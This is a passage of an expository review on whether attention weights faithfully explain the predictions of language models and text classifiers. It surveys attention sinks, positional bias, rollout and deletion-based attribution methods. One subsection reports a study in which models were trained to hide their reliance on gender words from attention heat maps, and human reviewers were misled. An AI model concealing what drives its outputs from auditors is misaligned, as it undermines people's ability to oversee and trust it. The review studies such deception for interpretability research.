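Barbero and colleagues removed the start marker from the input of a model with about 120 million parameters that had been trained with the marker always in first place. The loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which means that the probability the model typically gave the correct next token fell from about 1 in 15 to about 1 in 1,900. A model trained without a fixed marker formed a sink on whatever token came first, and its loss was almost the same with a marker (2.69) as without one (2.70). That model relied on having some token in first place to absorb attention, whatever the token meant.

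A sink can therefore rank high on attention and pass a deletion test without explaining anything about a particular answer. This may partly explain the collapse H2O's designers saw when they masked the tokens with the highest summed scores. Eviction methods still have to keep the sink. Shijo and Yoshihama, whose score includes the value norm, always retain the first four tokens. Go and Park don't need this rule, because the sink usually ranks high on their deletion score. Someone making a heat map would want to leave the sink out, but ignoring the first token may not be enough, because sinks can also form on other tokens with little meaning.

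Newer architectures can remove most of the sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a gate that multiplies each component of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1. The model computes these numbers from the hidden state at the current position, so it can switch a head off by setting them close to 0. In the experiments, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the models performed slightly better overall. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use this gate.

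Attention weights in a gated model no longer concentrate on the first token, but they don't reflect the effect of the gate. A weight of 0.6 adds the same amount to the summed score whether the gate is open or nearly closed. In a gated Qwen model with about one billion parameters, Kim and colleagues found that less than 5% of the energy (squared size) remained after the gate in the several directions of the attention output they examined.

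### Position in the text

As the earlier three-token example showed, summed scores favour early tokens even when every position spreads its attention evenly. With four tokens, the scores are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. In general, position *t* gives 1/*t* to each token it can see, so in a text of *n* tokens, token *j* scores

$$S_j = \frac{1}{j} + \frac{1}{j+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the first token would score 7.49, the 500th 0.69 and the last 0.001.

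*AhaKV* proves that the bias doesn't require perfectly even attention. The proof treats queries and keys as random, so each position gives the same expected weight to every token it can see. Every position from *j* + 1 onwards therefore adds equally to the expected scores of tokens *j* and *j* + 1. Token *j* also receives weight from its own position, which can't see *j* + 1, so its expected score is higher. Queries and keys in a trained model aren't random, but the pattern also appeared in one head of a LLaMA 2 model reading 3,600 tokens, where eviction based on H2O's score disproportionately removed tokens after position 1,500.

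To correct this, *AhaKV* proposes adding up attention only from the most recent positions. If only the last two positions count in the four-token example, the scores become 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.25. The first three tokens now score equally, but the fourth still scores less because the third position cannot attend to it. This does little harm in practice, since eviction methods usually keep the most recent tokens anyway. The corrected score is still incomplete as an explanation because it ignores attention from the middle of the text, where another position may have picked up a token's information and passed it on.

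A second correction is for text length. As the number of tokens grows, the softmax spreads its weight over more of them, and the differences between their weights shrink. *AhaKV* therefore sharpens the attention distribution by an amount that depends on the text length and on the number of tokens the cache can hold. This may be sensible for eviction, but it makes a token's importance score depend partly on the available memory, which has nothing to do with why the model gave its answer.

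With even attention, dividing each token's sum by the number of positions that could attend to it, much as Seeger and colleagues do, gives 0.52, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25. Early tokens still have an advantage, but a smaller one. But models often attend strongly to nearby tokens, and averaging can then reverse the bias. Suppose each position after the first gives half of its attention to itself and divides the rest evenly among the earlier tokens. The sums are 1.92, 0.92, 0.67 and 0.50, and the averages are 0.48, 0.31, 0.33 and 0.50, so the token with the lowest sum has the highest average. *PACT* (Dhouib, Vanier and colleagues, 2025) reports this reversal in the scores of image tokens.

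Part of the early tokens' advantage is real. Barbero and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models of this type are more sensitive to tokens near the start, because early information has more routes to the final position. A correction that made all positions equal on average might therefore remove some real influence along with the bias. Estimating that influence requires following information through the layers, which a sum of attention weights doesn't do.

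### Mixing across layers

Wang and colleagues assumed that a token's information mostly stays at its own position, while Goyal and colleagues found that it spreads to others. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, found evidence for both in BERT. They could largely recover the original word from the hidden state at its position, although this was harder in deeper layers. When they used gradients to trace hidden states back to the input, they also found that other words contributed heavily. So the hidden state at "bank" may remain recognisable as "bank" while much of its content comes from the rest of the sentence. If a later head attends to it, the attention weight doesn't show which part of the content the head used.

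Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to follow the mixing, called attention rollout. It averages the attention weights over the heads of each layer and writes them as a matrix $A^{(\ell)}$, with one row for each position that attends and one column for each position that receives attention. It then averages this matrix with the identity matrix *I*, which represents the residual connection, and multiplies the results over all *L* layers:

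$$R = \tilde{A}^{(L)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(2)}\tilde{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(\ell)} + I\right)$$

Each row of *R* adds up to 1 and estimates how much of the final hidden state at one position comes from each input token. Multiplication is natural here because information travels in steps. If half of position 3's content comes from position 2, and half of position 2's content had already come from token 1, then a quarter of position 3's content comes from token 1.

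Suppose a model has two layers with one attention head each, reads three tokens X, Y and Z, and predicts the next word from the position of Z. In the first layer, Y gives 0.8 of its attention to X and 0.2 to itself, while X and Z attend only to themselves. In the second layer, Z gives 0.9 to Y and 0.1 to itself, while X and Y attend only to themselves.

| Token | Attention from all positions, summed over both layers | Attention from Z, summed over both layers | Rollout for Z |
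|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.8 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Y | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Z | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

Z never attends to X, so counting only the attention from Z gives X a score of zero. Yet information from X reaches Z through Y, and rollout assigns X a share of 0.18. Counting attention from all positions, as SpAtten does, overrates X. It ranks X first, partly because X attends to itself in both layers, and the full ranking is the reverse of the one from rollout.

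A theorem by Barbero and colleagues supports multiplying attention weights across layers. It gives an upper bound on how much a small change to one input token can alter the final hidden state at another position. The bound adds up all the routes through the layers that connect the two, and each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it, with an extra term for the residual connection. This is close to the rollout formula, but the actual influence may be much smaller than the bound. The derivation also treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token can change where the model attends.

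Rollout improves on the sum in one respect but shares most of its other faults. It ignores the value vectors, so it counts attention to a sink as if the sink passed on content. It assigns equal shares to the residual connection and the attention step, whatever their actual sizes, and it leaves out the feed-forward steps. It also favors the first token because of its position. In a language model, the first token attends only to itself, so any share rollout assigns to it at one layer can't move to another token at a deeper layer. Since the softmax gives every visible token some weight, the first token's share can only grow with each layer, and in a deep enough model it would approach 1.

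### Different attention patterns with the same result

Even within one head, different attention weights can produce the same output. In the earlier example with values 0, 1 and 10, the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gave an output of 1.2. The weights 0.88, 0 and 0.12 also give 1.2, as do 0, 0.978 and 0.022. Token A could therefore receive most of the attention or none of it without changing the head's output.

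Brunner and colleagues proved that in long texts, many different sets of attention weights produce the same output. With *n* tokens and value vectors of *d* numbers, the output imposes *d* conditions on the *n* weights, and the requirement that they add up to 1 imposes one more. The output therefore doesn't determine the weights when *n* is larger than *d* + 1. In the smaller version of BERT, *d* is 64, so this happens in any text longer than 65 tokens. Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output and called the remainder "effective attention".

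The result means that part of the difference between two weights can have no effect on the answer, and a summed score includes that part. The weights still aren't arbitrary, because the model computes one particular set from its queries and keys and uses that set to produce its output.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows how much attention can vary across a whole model. Wen, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on bounded Dyck grammars, which are sets of correctly nested brackets with a limit on nesting depth. After "[", for example, the only closing bracket that can come next is "]". An obvious solution is to attend to the most recent bracket that is still open, and a person could easily tell from that pattern what the model was doing.

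Wen and colleagues proved that the model doesn't need this pattern. Under some technical conditions, the two-layer models they analysed only need each matched pair of brackets to have no net effect on the direction of the attention output. In "[()", the contributions of "(" and ")" would cancel, leaving the information about "[" for the feed-forward step to use. Many attention patterns allow this, including perfectly even attention. When they fixed the attention to be even, models still reached more than 99% accuracy.

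Ordinary training also produced varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained each type of two-layer model from 40 random starting points and compared the models' patterns on the same sequence by summing the squared differences between their attention weights. The average difference between two models was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the model received information about position. Two random patterns would differ by 2.85. All the trained models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. The average difference fell to 0.24 when the researchers restricted the first layer to pass on only the type and depth of each bracket.

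These were tiny models on an artificial task, and Wen and colleagues don't rule out that readable attention patterns can emerge. Variation between models also doesn't prove that attention is unfaithful in any one of them, since two models may solve the same task differently. The model with even attention is a clearer counterexample. Its predictions depend on which brackets are still open, but its summed scores would be the same for every bracket sequence of a given length, falling steadily from the first bracket to the last.

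## Experiments that change the attention weights

Very different attention weights can produce the same output in theory, but the mathematics doesn't show how often this happens in trained models. Four papers from 2019 investigated this by changing the attention weights of trained models and checking whether the predictions changed, or by training models to have unusual weights. They disagreed about what the results meant.

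Most of their models were small text classifiers. A typical one used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text forwards and backwards and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then took a weighted sum of the hidden states, and a final layer classified the result. Such a model is about the simplest case for testing whether attention shows influence, because it has only one set of attention weights per text and there is no need to combine weights across heads or layers.

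### Agreement with other measures

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient estimates how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently.

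For the LSTM models, the average tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out, depending on the task and the predicted class. Two rankings with a tau of 0.47 order about 74% of pairs the same way, compared with 54% at a tau of 0.08, barely better than chance.

Attention agreed with gradients much more closely in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, with average agreement ranging from 0.48 to 0.84. When the task was to tell posts about hockey from posts about baseball, agreement was about 0.65 in the simpler model and about 0.1 in the LSTM. The difference probably arises because the LSTM mixes information between words before the attention layer weights them.

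Kendall's tau is a weak measure here because a long text contains many irrelevant words whose order in any ranking is largely noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but noted that, on nearly every task, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention. Noise alone should have lowered all of these correlations. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that the rankings agree on the top few words, which are the ones a reader notices in a heat map.

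### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and replaced the attention weights. In one experiment they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even in texts where one word had received most of the attention.

In another experiment, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They often found weights that were almost completely different. In a negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", while the replacement weights highlighted "was". With either set, the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. They argued that a heat map of the weights is misleading if a very different one would have produced the same prediction.

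The exception was identifying patients with diabetes from hospital records, where shuffling the weights changed the LSTM's positive predictions a great deal. A few words in these records are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the model presumably needed to attend to them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but thought the replacement weights were a weak test. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters it learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, and did not show that any trained model would produce them.

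The search also had a lot of freedom. An average review in the IMDb collection of film reviews has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces them to one number, so many sets of weights give the same result. It is therefore unsurprising that the search succeeded. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention might provide an explanation, even if it isn't the only one.

This last argument works better for plausible explanations than for faithful ones. If "waste" and "was" are interchangeable to the classifier, a heat map that highlights only "waste" leaves out something important about how the model works. But the objection about hand-made weights is sound, because showing that the final layer tolerates other weights doesn't show that the original weights had no effect.

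### Four tests of Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, also on LSTM classifiers. They first trained models whose attention gave every token equal weight. If these models did as well as ordinary ones, the task didn't need attention, and its attention weights would be a poor test case. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, and has a maximum of 1. Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on hockey and baseball. Attention therefore hardly mattered on the hockey and baseball task, which had the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's study.

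They then trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much the starting point alone changes the attention weights. On short film-review sentences, the weights were fairly stable. On records of patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot, so it is less surprising that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights for those records.

The third test imposed the attention weights from a trained LSTM on a simple network that processes each word separately. It compared these weights with uniform weights, weights the simple network learned itself, and weights from an "adversary". The adversary, the subject of the fourth test, was a complete LSTM model trained to imitate the original model's predictions while attending to different words.

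| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network had higher F1 scores in the table with the LSTM's weights than with the weights it learned itself. Its scores with the adversary's weights were much lower on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that ordinary attention weights are not arbitrary and contain some measure of word importance that is useful outside the model that produced them.

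That conclusion is fair, but attention weights can be useful to another network without being faithful to the model they came from. On IMDb, the adversary scored 0.905, as good as the original model, while the simple network scored only 0.700 with the same weights. The adversary could attend to an uninformative word and still classify the review correctly, because the LSTM had already spread information from the rest of the review to that position. The simple network doesn't mix information across positions, so it needs weights on the informative words themselves. The test therefore shows that ordinary attention tends to pick out words that are informative for the task, but it doesn't show how far the LSTM relied on them.

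With the adversary, Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed part of Jain and Wallace's claim under stricter conditions. On all four tasks, they found complete models with clearly different attention from the original model and about the same F1 score. The differences in attention were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found by optimising attention for each text separately, and increasing them usually made the predictions drift from the original model's.

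### Removing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked how many attention weights they had to remove before a classifier changed its decision. They set weights in the final attention layer to zero, scaled up the rest to sum to 1, and ran the classifier with the new weights. If attention identifies what a decision depends on, removing a few of the highest weights should change the decision.

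Their 24 models classified texts into five or ten categories. Some had two attention layers, one over the words in each sentence and one over the sentences. In the recurrent models of this type, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed only about 9% to 14% of decisions, although a text typically had ten sentences or fewer. Removing the highest weight still almost always affected the output more than removing a randomly chosen one. When it didn't, the two weights were usually close.

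They then removed attention weights one at a time, from the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. They ranked the weights by size, at random, and by gradient, which estimates how strongly the decision responds to each weight. Ranking by size usually took fewer removals than the random order. But in ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking took fewer removals than ranking by size for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

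In 14 of the 24 models, however, removing only the item with the highest attention changed the decision more often than removing only the item with the highest gradient. Serrano and Smith inferred that the gradient's advantage must come from cases that need several removals. Attention may therefore be reasonably good at finding one important item but worse at finding the smallest group of items that a decision depends on.

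Many decisions changed only after many weights had been removed. For some combinations of model, dataset and ranking, the median text kept its classification until almost every weight had been removed. This is partly a failure of attention and partly a sign that no small set of hidden states could explain the decision. If hundreds of hidden states each contain enough information for the decision, even a perfect ranking can't narrow the explanation to five. Decisions changed much sooner in models that combined information only from nearby words, and sooner still in models that didn't combine information across words. In these last models, ranking by attention generally worked at least as well as ranking by gradients.

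### Why the predictions barely moved

Tutek and Šnajder later explained this tolerance with a simple calculation. Let $s_i$ be the score the final layer would give if all the attention went to position *i*. Because that layer is linear, its score for the whole text is

$$s = \sum_i a_i s_i$$

If every position has a score of about 2, their weighted average is about 2 whatever the attention weights are. On a news classification task, an ordinary LSTM assigned an average probability of 0.887 to the right answer when it used a single hidden state, whichever word that state belonged to. The hidden state of almost any word in the article, including "the", was apparently enough to classify it.

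They also trained LSTMs with a penalty that kept each hidden state close to the vector of its own word. On film-review sentences, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 5.0 points (on a scale of 100) in an ordinary LSTM and by 18.0 in the penalised version. The penalty itself lowered F1 by only 0.7 points. So attention weights can matter a great deal in a recurrent model if its hidden states stay close to their word vectors.

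Shuffling the attention weights did less harm to ordinary LSTMs with more layers. On film-review sentences, it lowered performance by 5.0 points with one layer and 0.7 with three. On the hockey and baseball task, the drop went from 14.1 points to 0. These results, which Tutek and Šnajder called preliminary, suggest that more processing before the attention layer makes its weights less informative.

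### Models that hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to give almost no attention to certain words while still using them. One task was to identify the gender of the person in a biography, with labels based entirely on pronouns. Without the pronouns, BERT reached 72.8% accuracy. With them, it reached 100% and gave gender words 80.8% of the measured attention, averaged over heads. After BERT was trained to give gender words little attention, they received less than 0.001% of it, but accuracy was still 99.9%, which the model could not have reached without using the pronouns.

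Information from the gender words affected the output by different routes in different models. In the LSTM, it spread to neighbouring words, so the model still classified more than 99% of biographies correctly when Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on gender words to exactly zero. In a model without any mixing between words, accuracy fell to about 50%, which shows that the model still depended on its tiny attention weights. Its vectors for the gender words had become much longer during training, which offset the small weights. Multiplying attention by vector length, as some eviction methods do, would at least partly reveal this model's reliance on gender words, but not the LSTM's.

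The training did not always succeed. When the models judged film reviews with an irrelevant sentence attached, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0% as its attention moved away from the review, while BERT's accuracy stayed above 90%.

Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students the attention weights of LSTM models that distinguished surgeons from other physicians. Both the model with ordinary attention and the one with altered attention used gender, and both were about 96% accurate. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary attention, but none when they saw the altered attention. The students rated the altered attention almost as trustworthy as the ordinary attention, at 2.67 compared with 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4.

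These experiments show that a model can rely on a token that gets little attention, so low attention doesn't rule out reliance. This matters to an auditor who depends on a developer's heat maps. The experiments don't show that ordinary training produces such models, and Pruthi and colleagues left open whether an ordinary model's attention is informative.

### Did the token push the output up or down?

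Even when a token with high attention does influence the prediction, it may have counted against it. Liu and colleagues used their faithfulness violation test to measure how often this happens. The test removes the token with the largest explanation weight. If that weight is positive but the model becomes more confident in its original prediction, the explanation has the wrong sign for the token's influence, and the test counts this as a violation.

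They compared raw attention with attention multiplied by its gradient, which can be positive or negative. To see which part of the gradient helped, they also tested its size and sign separately. The table shows the share of violations for Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, news articles, and questions about images.

| Explanation weight | Yelp | News | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
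| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues emphasised that attention lacks a sign, but the table suggests that it also tends to rank the wrong token first. Multiplying by the sign only adds a direction and leaves the same token at the top. Multiplying by the size can change the top token without adding a direction, and it reduced violations just as much on Yelp and more on news.

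On a model that answers questions about images, standard measures such as sufficiency gave similar results whether or not an explanation mistook the direction of the evidence. A heat map can therefore score well on those measures while highlighting evidence against the answer. Such violations also became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers to their text classifiers, for nearly every explanation method they tried.

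Whether a token supports or opposes the model's verdict may not matter for pruning. A pruning method meant to preserve the model's output should keep "horrible" in a mixed review even if the verdict is positive. But presenting "horrible" as a reason for that verdict would be a serious mistake in an explanation.

### What carries over to language models

The numbers from the LSTM studies don't apply to deep transformers. An LSTM can move information between words without attention, so its output may depend little on its single attention layer. In a transformer, attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Shuffling every attention weight in every layer would almost certainly break the model. Serrano and Smith warned that transformers might behave differently.

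The explanation for the LSTM results does apply to transformers, because they also mix information across positions and can do so in every layer. Summing the weights is another problem because it counts all heads equally. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites work from 2019 in which the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important for performance.

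In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) defend attention as an explanation in transformers and argue that the formal case against it is wrong. They separate an "efficient" part of the attention weights from the rest and report that this part has a causal role in tasks that depend on context. Even if they are right, their result supports using only the efficient part, whereas pruning methods add up the raw weights.

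Changing a language model's attention weights can change what it writes. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced PASTA, a method that lets a user mark part of a prompt and reduces the attention that selected heads give to everything else. This steers the output toward the marked text. According to *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), methods of this kind can make models follow instructions better. However, improving a model by changing its attention weights gives little evidence about whether the original weights explained its answers.

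Other interventions had little effect. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), researchers asked models whether the user believed a certain claim. They reduced attention to that claim in all layers while the model generated its answer. Besides their two main models, they tested eight others with up to 70 billion parameters, and accuracy changed by at most 1% in seven of the eight. Information about the claim may already have spread to other positions while the model processed the prompt, so this doesn't show that the claim was irrelevant to the answer.

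### Redistributing attention in GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether extra attention to function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) helps language models use earlier text. Some researchers think these tokens help a model carry information forward. Dangal and Shakya added a constant of up to 2 to the tokens' attention scores before the softmax, in every head and layer of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models, which range from 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters.

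Dangal and Shakya report that, at the strongest setting, attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% to 24%. This is surprisingly little, because adding 2 to a token's score before the softmax multiplies its exponentiated score by about 7.4. In a single head, the increase would be this small only if function tokens already had about 80% of the attention. The starting values are also nearly the same as the average attention to all tokens five positions back, so the check may have included other tokens. If it did, attention to function tokens rose by more than the reported amount. Dangal and Shakya did not check the shift at longer distances, where they report some of their most important null results.

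They give the effects in percentage points of "degradation", with positive numbers here meaning improvement.

| Model | Random seeds | Largest improvement | Largest harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | 0.33 (not significant) | none reported |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | 2.82, at 15 tokens | −1.53, at 40 tokens |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | none significant | none reported |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | none reported | −5.03, at 10 tokens |

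In OPT, the change helped by 1.6 points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and hurt by 0.3 points at 40 to 90. Dangal and Shakya treat the harm to the larger LLaMA model as preliminary because they had only two seeds. They also tested many distances and four strengths in OPT, so some of those comparisons would look significant by chance, and the OPT results need caution too.

A bigger problem is that the percentage points may not measure model behaviour. The paper's only formula for degradation defines it as the fall in average attention with distance, not as a fall in prediction accuracy. If the reported figures use that formula, the experiment shows only how one attention statistic responds to a change in attention. The definition doesn't support the paper's interpretation of the results as effects on how well the models use context.

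In a separate experiment that measured behaviour, Dangal and Shakya gave models four facts about people with invented names and checked whether the correct name ranked above the other three. When the fact was 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-1B in 58.5%, compared with about 25% by chance. Average attention at that distance had fallen by 82% in OPT and by 90% in LLaMA-1B, so the model with the smaller fall did better. This is what the decline in attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya describe it as the opposite. Two models are too few to establish a relationship either way.

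The trend within each model is better evidence for their view. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, success rose from 36.0% to 84.0% in OPT and from 35.5% to 58.5% in LLaMA-1B, while average attention fell steeply. But a greater distance also put more text between the facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

The same paper contains evidence that function tokens matter, at least in OPT. When line breaks replaced all prepositions in the 50 tokens before a target word, the word's probability fell by 0.094, compared with 0.063 when they replaced the same number of random content words. In GPT-2, prepositions mattered more than content words at only about a third of the distances. Adding commas at clause boundaries lowered the probability in GPT-2 much less than adding content words at random positions (0.007 versus 0.029 at 80 tokens). But a random word in a random place disrupts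 a sentence more than a well-placed comma, so position may account for much of that difference.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through the information in their hidden states, not through the attention they receive. But an earlier token's hidden state can affect a later position only if some head attends to that token or to a position that already contains information from it, so the two are not really alternatives. A more defensible conclusion is that the amount of attention a token receives doesn't measure its influence. Giving a token more attention than the model learned to give it also doesn't test whether the learned amount reflects the token's importance, because a model may rely heavily on a preposition without benefiting from attending to it more.

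They also warn that cache eviction methods such as H2O may discard tokens whose hidden states still matter. That is possible, but their intervention left every token in place, so it can't show how removing a token affects the model.

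## Experiments that delete tokens from the prompt

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on part of a prompt is to delete that part and see how the answer changes. Unlike pruning in a late layer, deletion from the prompt removes the text before its information can spread to other positions. Since 2024, researchers have done this with language models that have billions of parameters and compared the results with attention scores.

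### Scoring an explanation by deletion

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gave language models a text and a question or instruction about it, then asked which sentences of the text caused the model to write a particular statement. This differs from asking which sentences support the statement, because a sentence that the model misreads can cause a false statement without supporting it.

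They judged explanations by two measures. The first, the top-*k* drop, removes the *k* sentences with the highest scores and compares the probability of the original statement before and after:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(\text{statement} \mid \text{full text}) - \log p(\text{statement} \mid \text{text without the top } k)$$

This is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale, which suits long statements because the probability of writing any exact sentence is tiny. If the probability falls to a tenth, the log probability drops by 2.3. A larger drop means that the sentences identified by the explanation mattered more.

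The top-*k* drop tests only the top of the ranking. The second measure, the linear datamodeling score, tests all the scores by deleting many random sets of sentences. After each deletion, the scores of the remaining sentences are added up. The measure is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the statement. For example, if an explanation gives sentences A, B and C the scores 5, 2 and 1, the sum is 3 after deleting A and 7 after deleting C, so the statement should be more probable after deleting C than after deleting A.

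| Sentences left in the text | Sum of their scores | Actual probability of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 6 | 0.80 |
| A | 5 | 0.30 |
| B and C | 3 | 0.70 |
| B | 2 | 0.10 |

The sums rank "A" above "B and C", but the actual probabilities rank "B and C" higher. The rank correlation is 0.8, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

The paper's explanation method is also called ContextCite. For each statement, it deletes random sets of sentences at least 32 times, fits a linear model to the results and uses the linear model's weights as the sentences' scores. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences because only two of them mattered much.

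Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with attention averaged over all heads and layers, using questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did "quite poorly" on Phi-3-mini. The Llama result is impressive because the attention score requires no deletions. But the Phi result means that average attention must be checked against deletions before anyone can rely on it in a new model.

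### Weighting the attention heads

A year later, Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked whether average attention fails because the weights lack the necessary information or because that information is lost in the averaging. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), keeps the attention weights but learns how much each head should count.

One example shows why this might help. Phi-3.5-mini read a report of an American football game and wrote that a kicker had scored field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. As it wrote this sentence, a head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words. Average attention counts all three heads equally, and it gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

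AT2 gives part *i* of the prompt the score

$$w_i = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\,\bar{a}^{(\ell,h)}_i$$

Here $\bar{a}^{(\ell,h)}_i$ is the attention that part *i* receives in head *h* of layer $\ell$, averaged over the tokens of the generated sentence, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned coefficient of that head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so the formula has 1,024 coefficients. If they are all equal, it reduces to average attention.

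Even the equal-weight version differs from the sums in SpAtten and H2O, because it counts only attention from the sentence it explains. Every token of that sentence can attend to the whole prompt, so early tokens don't score higher just because more tokens follow them. The comparison with AT2 therefore isolates the effect of counting all heads equally. The sums that pruning methods use have that problem too, and they also favor early tokens.

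Training the coefficients takes four steps:

1. Take a prompt and one sentence of the model's response.
2. Hide each token of the source text with probability one half, by preventing every position from attending to it, and record the new probability of the sentence. Repeat this 32 times.
3. For each of the 32 deletions, add up the scores of the tokens that were not hidden.
4. Adjust the coefficients so that these sums correlate more closely with the recorded probabilities (converted to log-odds).

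Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 training examples, so training took about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. After training, explaining a new answer requires no deletions. Computing the scores takes less than half as long as one run of the model, even when the software has not stored the attention weights.

The tests of AT2 used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets. Average attention again did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 outperformed both average attention and gradients. It did about as well as ContextCite's approach, which fits a separate linear model to many deletions for every answer and needs at least 32 runs of the language model per answer to match AT2.

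Average attention can fail badly. In one randomly chosen example, Phi-3.5-mini was asked whether the magazines *Life* and *Strictly Slots* were both monthly in 1998. For its answer, average attention picked out six sentences, all about other magazines, such as *Manga Life* and *Newport Life Magazine*. The method that used 256 deletions picked out one sentence about *Life* and three about *Strictly Slots*, but also several about an unrelated Japanese magazine.

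AT2 worked about as well with coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions as with coefficients learned from the task itself. This suggests that the coefficients reflect fairly stable differences between heads. In Phi-3.5-mini, the largest coefficients were mostly in the middle layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B they were spread more evenly. This may be why equal weighting works better for Llama than for Phi, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

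An equal-weight sum over heads can rank an irrelevant sentence above an important one, even when some heads clearly favor the important one. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, and attention in 20 of them tracks what the model uses. Each of those 20 gives 0.5 of its attention to the important sentence and 0.01 to the irrelevant one. Each of the other 980 gives 0.001 to the important sentence and 0.02 to the irrelevant one. The important sentence gets a total of 10.98 and the irrelevant one 19.8. Counting only the 20 useful heads gives 10 and 0.2.

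AT2 is therefore good evidence that attention weights contain information about what a model relies on. It also shows that recovering this information can require separate experiments to find the right heads. A pruning method that gives every head equal weight skips those experiments, so AT2's results are not evidence that the method's scores show what the model relies on.

Even with the best coefficients, AT2, like any heat map, can't represent interactions between tokens, because it adds up separate scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that attention helps the model assign probabilities to all the possible next words, not just the one it writes. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, and the weights don't show which evidence favoured "cat".

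AT2 also learns from deletions, and the paper uses deletions to evaluate it. The results show that attention weights can predict the effects of deletion. Whether they also show what the model relies on depends on how well deletion tests reliance.

### Reasoning traces and question answering

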